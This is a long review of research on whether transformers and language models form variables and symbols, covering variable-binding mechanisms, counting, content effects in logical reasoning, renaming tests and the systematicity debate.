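In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 tiny programs. Each program has 16 assignments, which set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and a last line that asks for the value of one letter. The digit is one to four steps away, and the remaining assignments form distracting chains. A shortened program looks like this:

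```
1  n = 7
2  g = n
3  t = 9
4  s = t
5  y = s
6  h = g
7  #y:
```

The last line is a query for y. Since y = s, s = t and t = 9, the answer is 9. If the query were for h, the answer would be 7.

For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%, close to chance. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network learned the shortcut of answering with the digit on line 1. It had a similar shortcut for line 2 when that line contained a digit. In the program above, the line-1 shortcut gives 7, which is right for h and wrong for y. The shortcut often worked because the program generator favoured long chains, and the digit at the end of a long chain tends to be near the top. At this stage the network did better on long chains than on single steps, which one would not expect if it were following the chains.

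Another transition began around step 14,000. Wu and colleagues date the last phase from step 34,000 to the end of training at step 105,400. During this phase, accuracy rose from 56% to more than 99.9%. Five more runs with different random starting points went through the same three phases.

To see how the trained network finds the answer, the researchers changed the digit at the end of the chain and copied vectors from the changed program into the original one. The places where this changed the answer lay mostly along the chain, at the tokens to the right of the equals signs. For the program above, the mechanism would work like this:

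1. The vector at "9" on line 3 holds the digit 9 and the name t.
2. At "t" on line 4, an attention head looks for the name t, finds it at the "9" on line 3, and copies the digit. The vector at this token now holds 9 and the name s.
3. At "s" on line 5, a head finds the name s on line 4 and copies the digit again. This vector now holds 9 and the name y.
4. The query finds the name y on line 5, and heads in layer 11 bring the digit to the final colon, where the network gives its answer.

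The residual stream serves as addressable memory in the sense that each right-hand token is a memory cell, with a name as its address and a digit as its contents. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests that the network represents the two steps in similar ways.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the name and the digit separately. They found 10 dimensions that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the name, then swapped each set between programs. The answer changed as expected in 92% of digit swaps and 87% of name swaps, so the two sets are approximate variables. The network doesn't seem to keep a full table of values in one place, because probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 31% of the assigned values, and the whole table in only 9% of cases.

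Removing 10% of the letter-digit combinations from the training programs made almost no difference to accuracy, so the network can bind a familiar letter to a familiar digit even if it never saw them paired in training. But the trained network still uses the line-1 shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, it sends that digit almost directly to the final colon, and the chain mechanism overrides the shortcut only when necessary. In programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy fell sharply if the answer was on line 1 and stayed high if it was further down, whereas in an ordinary program it makes no difference which line a variable was set on.

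The network also handled chains of up to 13 steps, although it had trained on chains of at most four. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of a systematic mechanism, but the one they traced moves the digit roughly one step per layer, which is too slow for 13 steps. Even in four-step programs, the researchers could trace the digit only through the second assignment. Also, if the test programs had the usual 16 assignments, only three lines would fall outside a 13-step chain, so the network could often pick the right digit without following the chain.

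### Letters without values

In those programs, the network can look up the value of every letter. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) made this lookup impossible in *In-Context Algebra*. They trained a four-layer transformer on equations such as "ab = c", in which the letters stand for elements of a finite group, a small set with an operation somewhat like adding hours on a clock. The assignment changes with every sequence, so a letter means nothing outside its own sequence.

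The strategies that Todd and colleagues found can solve these problems without working out which element each letter stands for. Suppose a group has only the letters a, b and c, and the network has seen aa = b and ab = c. In a group, multiplying a by different letters always gives different results, so ac can be neither b nor c and must be a. The network seems to do this with two subspaces, one for the letters that belong to the same group and another for the letters it can rule out. When the researchers combined the group from one sequence with the exclusions from another, the network gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. They had trained the subspace to produce this result, so the figure may be somewhat inflated.

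The contents of the two subspaces can change, but they are a set of letters, and the method does not require a slot for the value of *a*. With this method, the network was right only about 60% of the time on problems that required chaining several facts together. This skill appeared last in training, after copying and elimination.

### A running count or a fresh calculation

Grant and colleagues compared different types of network on a counting task. The network reads 1 to 20 D tokens, followed by a trigger token T. It must then produce the same number of R tokens and stop. The training data contains no explicit label for the number.

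A recurrent network reads one token at a time and has to pass everything it will need later through a single vector. Using distributed alignment search, Grant and colleagues found that their recurrent networks keep a count that rises with every D and falls with every R, and end the sequence when it reaches 0. A program with separate counts for D and R fitted less well. In one network, two neurons followed the count closely, but swapping both produced the predicted behaviour only 40% of the time, because the count was spread over a subspace and those two neurons carried too little of it.

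The count behaves only approximately like a whole number. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large and when they were far apart, whereas a computer can overwrite 3 with 17 as easily as with 4. Grant and colleagues therefore call the count a graded variable, and note that people's judgments of quantity show similar effects. Part of the pattern may arise because the network gets more training on small numbers, since it passes through 3 whenever it counts to 17. The data used to train the search had the same bias towards small numbers.

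The researchers also trained two-layer transformers, which solved the task with more than 99% accuracy. After the first layer, they replaced the whole vector at the latest token with one from a sequence at a different count. The network carried on with the original sequence in 96% of cases. If this vector held a running count, the network should have continued from the new number.

These transformers appear to recompute the answer at every step. After three D tokens and two R tokens, the calculation is

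```
token          D    D    D    T    R    R
contribution  +1   +1   +1    0   −1   −1     total = 1
```

The total isn't 0, so the network produces another R. At the next step it computes the total over the whole sequence, gets 0 and stops. In a simpler one-layer transformer, the researchers added or removed such contributions inside the attention calculation, and the stopping point moved as predicted every time. The two-layer networks also relied partly on token positions. Swapping individual contributions worked 80% of the time, and 93.5% after the researchers put meaningless tokens among the Ds so that position no longer indicated the count.

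A two-layer transformer has too few layers to keep a running count. Each token needs the previous token's count, which is available only after the layer that computes it. Each update therefore takes another attention layer, and counting to ten would take about ten layers. The network that Wu and colleagues trained had twelve layers for chains of up to four steps, enough to pass a digit from token to token. A language model that writes out its intermediate steps avoids this limit because each number it writes becomes a new input.

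So two networks can count equally well even if only one stores a count, and their answers alone won't show which one does. A transformer without a running state can still handle long sequences. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. One layer can do this for pairs of digits, the next for pairs of pairs, and so on, so about 10 layers are enough for 1,000 digits. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that transformers can also differ from each other. When trained to follow a series of reorderings of a few objects, some showed signs of one algorithm and others showed signs of a different one.

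The difference matters when a program keeps reassigning its variables. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned such reorderings into code that reassigns variables and sometimes prints their values. Certain recurrent networks learned to track the values, while transformers still failed.

### Variable and value in a token's vector

Transformers can also form graded variables when the calculation is short enough. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens. One token gives the value of a cause, either positive or negative, and the other two give the values of its effects. For instance, the cause could be whether it rained, and the effects whether the pavement is wet and whether people carry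 umbrellas. Each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability, such as 0.8. The tokens come in random order, so the network sometimes has to predict the cause from one or both effects.

Every combination of variable and value has its own token, such as "wet pavement". Mohammadpour and Franke split each token's vector, measured from the average of its group, into three parts:

vector = part for the variable + part for the value + interaction

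Any set of vectors can be split this way, because the interaction takes up whatever is left over, so the sizes of the parts are more informative than the split itself. The part for the variable was by far the largest, and most of the difference between positive and negative lay along a direction that all three variables shared. The interaction was not zero, mainly because the cause's two values were arranged somewhat differently from those of the effects.

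The rest of the calculation follows from this arrangement. The network's attention roughly averages the tokens it has seen. The three variable parts add up to zero, so averaging any two gives a vector that points directly away from the third, which identifies the variable that is still missing. The value parts of two effects reinforce each other if the effects agree and cancel if they don't, leaving a direction that represents the network's estimate of the cause as positive, negative or undecided.

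The direction doesn't record how strong the evidence is. If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, one positive effect makes a positive cause 4 times as likely as a negative one, and two make it 16 times as likely. Most of this difference comes from a later step that rescales the vector to a standard size.

Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the vector along the belief direction. The predictions for the cause and the unseen effect changed together, in almost the proportions that probability theory requires. This is good evidence that the direction works as a variable, because a direction that only made one output token more likely would not have kept the two predictions consistent.

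The researchers also trained each network on three sets of tokens, and for one set they never trained it to predict the cause from both effects. The network could still make this prediction, but with less confidence than it should have had, so the mechanism carried over only approximately.

### The flip rate

A network's design or its training data may affect whether it forms a variable. Li and Webb separated the effects of the two using the ABA and ABB patterns. Their main networks were transformers the size of GPT-2 Small. Each prompt contained one complete example and the first two tokens of a second. The correct next token is "p" after "k m k p r" (ABA) and "r" after "k m m p r" (ABB).

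The role of the third token, A or B, determines the rule. Li and Webb averaged the activation vectors at this token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts to get e_B. Both sets use the same tokens, so the difference between the averages reflects the rule and no particular token. To turn an ABA prompt into an ABB prompt, they changed the vector z at the third token, at every layer:

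z_new = z − e_A + e_B

For an ABB prompt, they exchanged e_A and e_B. The flip rate is the share of test prompts for which the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires. In the example, a flip means answering "r" instead of "p" after "k m k p r".

A high flip rate means that one fixed change switches the rule whatever the tokens are, which is a good sign of a shared code for the role. The flip rate is also stricter than the causal mediation score, because the answer itself has to change. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network might have no code for the role, or might store the role at another token or in a form that adding a fixed vector can't change.

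Probes at the last token show that the representation changes from the role to the answer across layers. Li and Webb trained each probe on one rule and tested it on the other, so that a probe that had learned the role and one that had learned the correct token would give opposite results. In layers 0 to 4, the probes' predictions always matched the role. From layer 7 onwards, they always matched the correct token.

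### What the training data has to contain

Li and Webb then varied the training data in four ways.

| What they varied | Low flip rate | High flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

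Networks trained on very few examples got those examples right but failed on new ones, so they had memorised the data.

Tying tokens to roles is more revealing. In the extreme case, half the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then solve the task by learning which half each token belonged to, without comparing tokens within a prompt. These networks did almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles of the tokens, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while networks with much larger vocabularies still succeeded. They also measured the flip rates on these reversed prompts, so the low rate may be partly because some networks couldn't do the task on them.

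The size of the vocabulary matters, probably because it determines how often a network sees each example in training. With 50 tokens, the two rules have 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible examples. Each would appear about 400 times in the 2 million training prompts, often enough for a network to learn a table of examples and their rules. With 500 tokens, there are about 499,000 examples, each seen about four times. With 10,000 tokens, there are nearly 200 million, so most never appear, and comparing the tokens is the only method that works in general. Li and Webb conclude that their small-vocabulary networks began with a solution based on simple statistics of the tokens, but they don't show that these networks learned such a table.

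The comparison between two and ten rules is less well controlled than the others because the two rules are patterns of three tokens, while the ten are patterns of five, such as ABCBA. The higher flip rate could therefore come from the longer patterns, the greater number of rules, or both.

Wu and colleagues had a similar experience in early experiments, when their programs contained fewer distracting chains and networks could solve the task without binding, for example by choosing the digit that belonged to the longest chain. The researchers had to redesign the data before a general mechanism appeared.

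Even the networks trained on the most varied data didn't develop the symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads found in large models. Li and Webb suspect that these heads require training on a wider variety of rules and on prompts that leave the rule uncertain, but they haven't tested this.

### Networks without attention

Several features of transformers seem well suited to variables, so Li and Webb removed them one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000.

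- One network had separate MLP weights for every position, so it could not reuse what these parts had learned about a token in one place when the token appeared in another. Its flip rate was 100%.
- Another used a single matrix for queries, keys and values. This should make it harder to search for one thing and copy another, but the flip rate was again 100%.
- A third compared queries and keys with a small learned network instead of multiplying them. Its flip rate was about 90% on average and varied more between runs.

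Li and Webb then removed attention and trained a multilayer perceptron on the vectors of all the tokens, joined into one long list. It reached 100% in all five runs, but took about 40,000 steps to learn the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Tying tokens to roles reduced its flip rate much as it did for transformers.

The test is looser for this network because it has no separate vector for the third token, so Li and Webb had to add the difference between the rules to the vector for the whole prompt. The result shows that one fixed change can switch the rule, but it is weaker evidence of where the network stores the rule. They do not establish how the perceptron carries out the mechanism.

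This seems to contradict Marcus, whose argument about 1111 was aimed at this kind of network. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of that argument. It considers tasks such as telling pairs like AA from pairs like AB, tested on symbols that were absent from training. Ordinary multilayer perceptrons fail at this however much data they get. A suitably wide transformer can succeed, but the guarantee requires many examples and many different symbols, with none much more common than the rest.

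The two results are compatible because Li and Webb tested their perceptron on new combinations of familiar tokens, whereas Marcus's network had never been trained on a 1 in the last column. With 5 million training prompts, four different tokens per prompt and a vocabulary of 10,000, each token appeared about 2,000 times in the perceptron's training data, or roughly 500 times in each of the four places. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that very wide transformers also fail to copy symbols that were absent from training, unless a small adjustment is added to the attention heads.

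Li and Webb found a similar pattern when they trained networks to link entities with attributes. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". They changed the vector at the final name from the average for questions about the first pair to the average for questions about the second, much like swapping binding IDs. This flipped the answer 100% of the time in both the transformer and the perceptron. The rate fell to 44% when each token could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five. However, the second attribute is always the fourth token in these prompts, so the vector might mean "copy the fourth token" rather than "find the attribute with tag 1".

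### Late switches and early losses

A network can do a task well long before it develops a variable for it. Li and Webb's transformer, trained with a vocabulary of 50, reached 95% accuracy while its flip rate was still 0%. The flip rate rose sharply after about 6.5 times as many training steps. This resembles grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later finds a general solution.

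A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the first stage. By the time it could do the task, its flip rate was already 96%. Li and Webb think it had too little capacity for the statistical solution, so it took longer to learn anything but learned the symbolic solution directly. The timing differs on other tasks. In the recurrent networks that Grant and colleagues trained, the count variable developed at about the same time as the ability to count.

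Networks can also lose a general solution. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied BERT models saved at different points in training. They replaced the noun and the adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors. A probe could then recognise the noun only if the model had worked out its part of speech from the rest of the sentence. The probe's accuracy rose early in training, then fell to chance. The researchers infer that the model relied less on context as it stored more information about each word in its embedding.

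This fits Li and Webb's results on tokens tied to roles. Most English words are usually nouns or adjectives, so memorising each word's part of speech works nearly every time. In an artificial version of the task, Anand and colleagues preserved the general solution by repeatedly resetting the embeddings during training. When they stopped the resets partway through, the network memorised common words and used context for rare and new ones.

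More varied data also makes a general solution last longer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that transformers trained on few tasks memorised them immediately, while those trained on a moderate number first approached the general solution and then began to memorise. With many tasks, they often kept the general solution throughout training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies one artificial setting, in which each task is a different random process. It estimates that a network trained on more than roughly 5,000 processes should not memorise any of them.

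There is less evidence about timing in language models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on prompts that pair items with labels. The earliest versions could already copy a label that occurred twice, after 21 billion tokens of training for the 1-billion-parameter model and 42 billion for the 7-billion-parameter one. Some prompts used each label only once, so the model had to find the label through the class it belonged to. The larger model could do this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens, but the smaller one had not learned it after 4 trillion.

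## Whether answers change when names and content change

A program that looks up Bob's country works the same way if Bob's name changes to Zoltan or the countries change to planets. Researchers can test whether a language model does too without looking inside it. *LGMT* (2026) states that, in logic problems, a sound reasoner must reach the same verdict when a name is replaced with a new one throughout the premises and conclusion. Some of Li and Webb's small networks failed a related test, in which tokens exchanged their usual roles. Large models from 2025 and 2026 do much better on such tests than their predecessors, though not on every task.

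### Believable and unbelievable arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. People find it hard to separate validity from truth. In an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. Psychologists call this a content effect. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested people and language models on the same new problems to see whether models show the effect too.

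In the easiest problems, people and models completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Both did well, and content made no significant difference. Content made a large difference when they judged syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, if all students read and some people who read are professors, it doesn't follow that some students are professors. People and models were both more likely to accept an argument of this form when its conclusion was believable, such as "some students write essays".

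The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, since only a D paired with something other than 3 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3. They do better when the rule is about who may drink alcohol. In Lampinen and colleagues' version, only the slowest 15% of participants beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The larger models did better than people overall, but most of these models also did best on realistic rules.

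Those models included PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 newer ones on 40 syllogisms in four versions each. Some versions used invented words, so "All calculators are machines" became "All blargs are zimons". The table gives results for six of the models. Belief bias is accuracy when logic and belief agree minus accuracy when they conflict.

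| Model | Accuracy | Same verdict for real and invented words | Belief bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 97.1% | 0.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99.0% | 96.5% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 92.1% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 81.0% | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 92.1% | 46.9 |

The large belief-bias figures for the least accurate models are misleading, because Poddar and colleagues count conclusions with invented words as unbelievable. Most of their invalid arguments therefore count as cases where logic and belief agree, and most of their valid ones as cases where they conflict. On their totals, a model that always answered "invalid" would be right in 64 of 82 cases of agreement and 20 of 78 cases of conflict, so it would show a belief bias of 52 points while ignoring the content. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this. It accepted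 only 16% of the valid arguments, which also explains its 92% consistency. The most accurate models don't have this problem, because a model that is right 99% of the time has little room for any bias.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a better-balanced set of 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. They define the content effect as

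½ [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))]

where A(valid, false), for example, is the accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions. They compared immediate answers with answers that the model gave after writing out its reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Type of argument | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
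| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Content effect | 35 points | 10 points |

For the newer Qwen3-14B, written reasoning reduced the content effect from 21 points to 1. Small models may still have a strong effect. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating logic from content, found one in Qwen3 4B, but warns that noise can look like a content effect in the competition's main score.

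Models that reason in writing before they answer still show the content effect on the Wason task. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rules about obligations ("If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves") and on arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. GPT-OSS-120b, one of the four reasoning models in the study, got all the obligation problems right but only 70% of the arbitrary ones. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 25 to 45 percentage points.

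This effect is large, but the rules differ in wording as well as content, because the obligation rules contain words such as "must" that the arbitrary rules lack. The errors are also milder than the scores suggest. On arbitrary rules, GPT-OSS-120b chose each of the two correct cards at least 95% of the time, and its usual mistake was to choose an extra card. That would make sense if it sometimes read "if" as "if and only if", since testing that rule requires turning over all four cards.

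People do far worse, with fewer than 10% choosing the right cards for an arbitrary rule. Even academic mathematicians, who work with variables every day, scored below 50% in one study that Lampinen and colleagues cite. So a content effect doesn't show that a reasoner has no variables. Models also resembled people on individual problems in the two easier tasks, where they tended to be less confident about problems that took people longer.

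Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may copy the mistakes in human writing, or they may learn the same shortcut as people because most of their training text is believable. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest a version of the second. Valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises and therefore true conclusions, so training data contains few examples where validity and truth differ.

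### New names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind in mathematics is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 school problems from a popular benchmark into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's overall drop was negligible. Changing the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

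They also pointed to variation between sets of 100 problems. Gemma2-9B, for example, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. But random errors alone could produce a gap this large. A solver with a one-in-five chance of error on each problem would typically show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 sets.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. The other models may still have been affected, because 100 original problems may be too few to detect a small drop.

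The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a Python program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed all the known quantities before solving the problem. Długosz and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma-2b has trouble binding quantities to objects, though they did not check this inside the model.

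All these models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a sample of 1,000 new versions and their originals. Its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the new versions. It answered only the original correctly in 18 of the 1,000 pairs, and only the new version correctly in five. The pairs come from only 100 templates, so a few awkward templates could account for much of the difference.

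*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reworded and reformatted the same 100 problems but kept the numbers. The stronger models still did well. But all four models, including o4-mini, did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of objecting. A procedure that ignored content would make the same mistake, so a good reasoner should sometimes take content into account.

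Results for more abstract problems are mixed. *INDUCTION* (2026) tests whether models can find a logical formula that fits a set of examples. In a pilot with 30 problems, it renamed P and Q to Foo and Bar, and the objects to dax1, dax2 and so on. GPT-5.2 went from 20 right answers to 22, and Gemini 3 went from 12 to 10. The sample is small, and this is an easy form of the test because P and Q were already meaningless.

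The clearest recent failure comes from *GRAIN* (2026), which tested models on finding the shortest path between two points in a network while varying the points' names. Open models did much worse when the names were random identifiers than when they were ordinary words or a numbered series. Closed models instead did slightly worse on real-world networks when the points were named v1, v2, v3 than when they had meaningful names. Most failures occurred while the model was working out from the text which points were connected, before it had to search for a path.

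### Shuffled alphabets

Before Yang and colleagues, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on letter-string analogies, such as changing [i j k] in the way that [a b c] changes to [a b d]. In 2023, they reported that it solved these problems about as well as people. But the ordinary alphabet appears very often in training text, so GPT-3 might have memorised which letter follows which without learning a general concept of "the next item".

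In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested whether the models' reasoning holds up when the alphabet is reordered. Suppose the alphabet begins h q d u m. If [h q d] changes to [h q u], then [q d u] should change to [q d m]. People still did well on simple problems like this, but the accuracy of GPT models fell sharply.

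Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also test counting. To find the letter after u, a model has to locate u in an unfamiliar list and count from there, and language models of the time were bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people.

If a model can solve an analogy problem once a computer does the counting, its original failure wasn't a failure to identify the pattern. But a system with a true variable for the order of the alphabet would find "the letter after u" as easily in a new order as in the usual one, and GPT-4 evidently could not. The experiments tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so they don't show how large the difference is today.

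### A hedgehog that has only been a subject

All these tests use familiar kinds of problem. A harder test is to put a familiar word in a role it has never had before. Many experiments have found that networks handle such new pairings of word and role badly, which McCoy and colleagues find puzzling. Their tests with left-out pairings suggest that a network's codes for different pairings share parts, so one would expect it to cope with new ones, just as people understand "purple walrus" the first time they hear it.

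In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as the subject of a sentence during training, the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as the object.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional vectors only for the combinations it has met. They illustrate this with a thought experiment about word2vec, an early model that stores one vector for each word in a table. Suppose the first number stands for gender and the second for royalty:

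```
man  = (1, 0)      woman = (−1, 0)
king = (1, 1)      queen = (−1, 1)
```

Then king − man + woman is (−1, 1), which is the vector for "queen". But word2vec doesn't calculate that vector from the other three. The vector starts as random numbers, and training moves it to (−1, 1) as the word appears in the text. If the text never contained "queen", the vector would keep its random starting values, such as (0.4, −0.7), even though someone who knew the pattern could work out where "queen" belongs.

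McCoy and colleagues were in that outside observer's position when they predicted the left-out vectors, because the network's training data had included those pairings.

Unlike a lookup table, a transformer has no separate entry for "hedgehog as object". It calculates that vector from the embedding of "hedgehog", using the same attention heads and MLPs as for every other object, so a failure must have some further cause. One possibility follows from Marcus's argument about 1111, that training corrects only what the network uses. The heads that handle objects may read a part of the embedding that plays no role when the word is a subject. If "hedgehog" is always a subject in training, nothing would correct that part. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether their explanation applies to networks more complex than a table.

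Current language models may not fail in the same way as the networks of 2020. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude that networks still compose familiar parts less reliably than people, but that the gap is "smaller than ever before". They note that language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in training. Even small networks improve when they are trained on many tasks that each require new combinations. People don't follow the rules perfectly either, and small networks trained this way can match human answers, including the mistakes, better than a purely symbolic model.

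The hedgehog test is hard to run on a large language model. Researchers would have to search trillions of tokens of training text to be sure that an ordinary noun had never appeared as an object, or train a model on text from which they had removed the sentences where it did.

### Right answers and written symbols

A model may pass a renaming test without following the rule that the researchers have in mind. Syllogisms have only 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 of which lead to a valid conclusion, so a model could replace the nouns with placeholders and look up the pattern in a memorised table. It would need slots for the nouns, but no rules of inference. A similar limit applies to *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on the rules of made-up languages. Across three families of rules, the models' answers shifted in the direction that the meaning of the rules predicts.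 The paper argues that this supports an explanation in terms of abstract representations, but acknowledges that it doesn't establish how the models implement them.

Written reasoning adds a second difficulty, because the text can provide exact, reusable slots that the model may lack internally. For example, a model might begin its answer to a syllogism by writing "Let A be labradors, B be dogs and C be canines". It can then work with "All A are B", and what it knows about dogs matters less. The written letters are symbols in the ordinary sense, and an A remains exactly an A however long the reasoning becomes.

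A correct answer after a page of written reasoning is weaker evidence of internal variables than a correct immediate answer, because a model that writes out its reasoning only has to get one short step right at a time. It still has to choose the right symbols and copy them to the right places, which takes some internal binding.

Bertolazzi and colleagues provide some evidence that written reasoning can change a model's answers without changing the underlying representations. In each model, they found one direction for "valid" and another for "true" by taking the difference between the average activation vectors for each answer and its opposite. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, and adding the "true" direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the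 similarity was higher. But when the models reasoned in writing, the content effect fell while the similarity stayed about the same.

Part of this similarity might come from the answer words. The directions worked only in late layers, where a model is preparing its next word, and "valid" and "true" have related meanings. However, Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the content effect when the models answered without writing out their reasoning. They took the average difference between activations on the validity task and on the truth task, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it to the models' activations. At the best layer, this lowered the effect from 35 points to 7 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 4 in Qwen3-14B. So a model's internal state affects how much content influences its immediate answers.

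Some systems do nearly all the symbolic work outside the network. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a system in which a language model translates each syllogism into logical formulas and a conventional theorem prover decides whether it is valid. The prover has true variables, so any remaining effect of content on the answers must come from the translation.

Kutakh's experiment suggests that some of the remaining errors in mathematics also arise in translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 points on the new versions when it reasoned in words. When it wrote a Python program, with real variables and exact arithmetic, it lost 1.7 points, which is not a significant difference. If the model misreads who has how many of what, the program carries out the wrong calculation.

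## Whether these patterns deserve to be called symbols

The variables in a Python program are symbols by any definition. Whether the patterns inside a transformer that writes such a program are also symbols depends partly on how "symbol" is defined, which cognitive scientists and philosophers have disagreed about since the 1980s.

### The argument from systematicity

The dispute was originally about the human mind. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argued that the mind is a symbol system and that neural networks could at best describe the hardware it runs on.

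1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Alice loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Alice.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts contain the same parts, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
3. A network without such parts and processes can't explain thought.
4. A network that has them is a symbol system built out of network units, so it isn't an alternative to one.

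Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system with such parts and processes "Classical". They compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The same rule works however complicated P and Q are, and the expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A". The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The labels are only there for human readers, and no part of the "A and B" node stands for A. Spreading each node over many units doesn't change this, because the pieces of a pattern count as constituents only if they have meanings of their own.

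Under this definition, a Classical machine may carry out many operations at once, and it needn't store explicit rules. But the structure of its symbols must cause its behaviour, so it isn't enough that an observer can describe the machine in symbols.

Critics have attacked the premises. According to Griffiths and colleagues, they often reply that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. The second premise also has a gap, because shared parts don't guarantee systematicity. For example, a program could accept "Alice loves Bob" and reject "Bob loves Alice". An operation that treats all names alike rules this out, and a network might learn one without anyone building it in.

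Current networks behave more systematically with some kinds of new input than with others. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish familiar words in new positions from entirely new sentence structures. On artificial benchmarks, standard transformers score almost perfectly on new positions, so the hedgehog errors of 2020 don't reflect a fixed limit. They fail almost completely on new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. But part of that failure came from quirks in the benchmark's notation for meanings, and scores improved once researchers removed them. Training on many tasks helps small networks, but critics found that they still fail when an instruction requires more repetitions than any in training.

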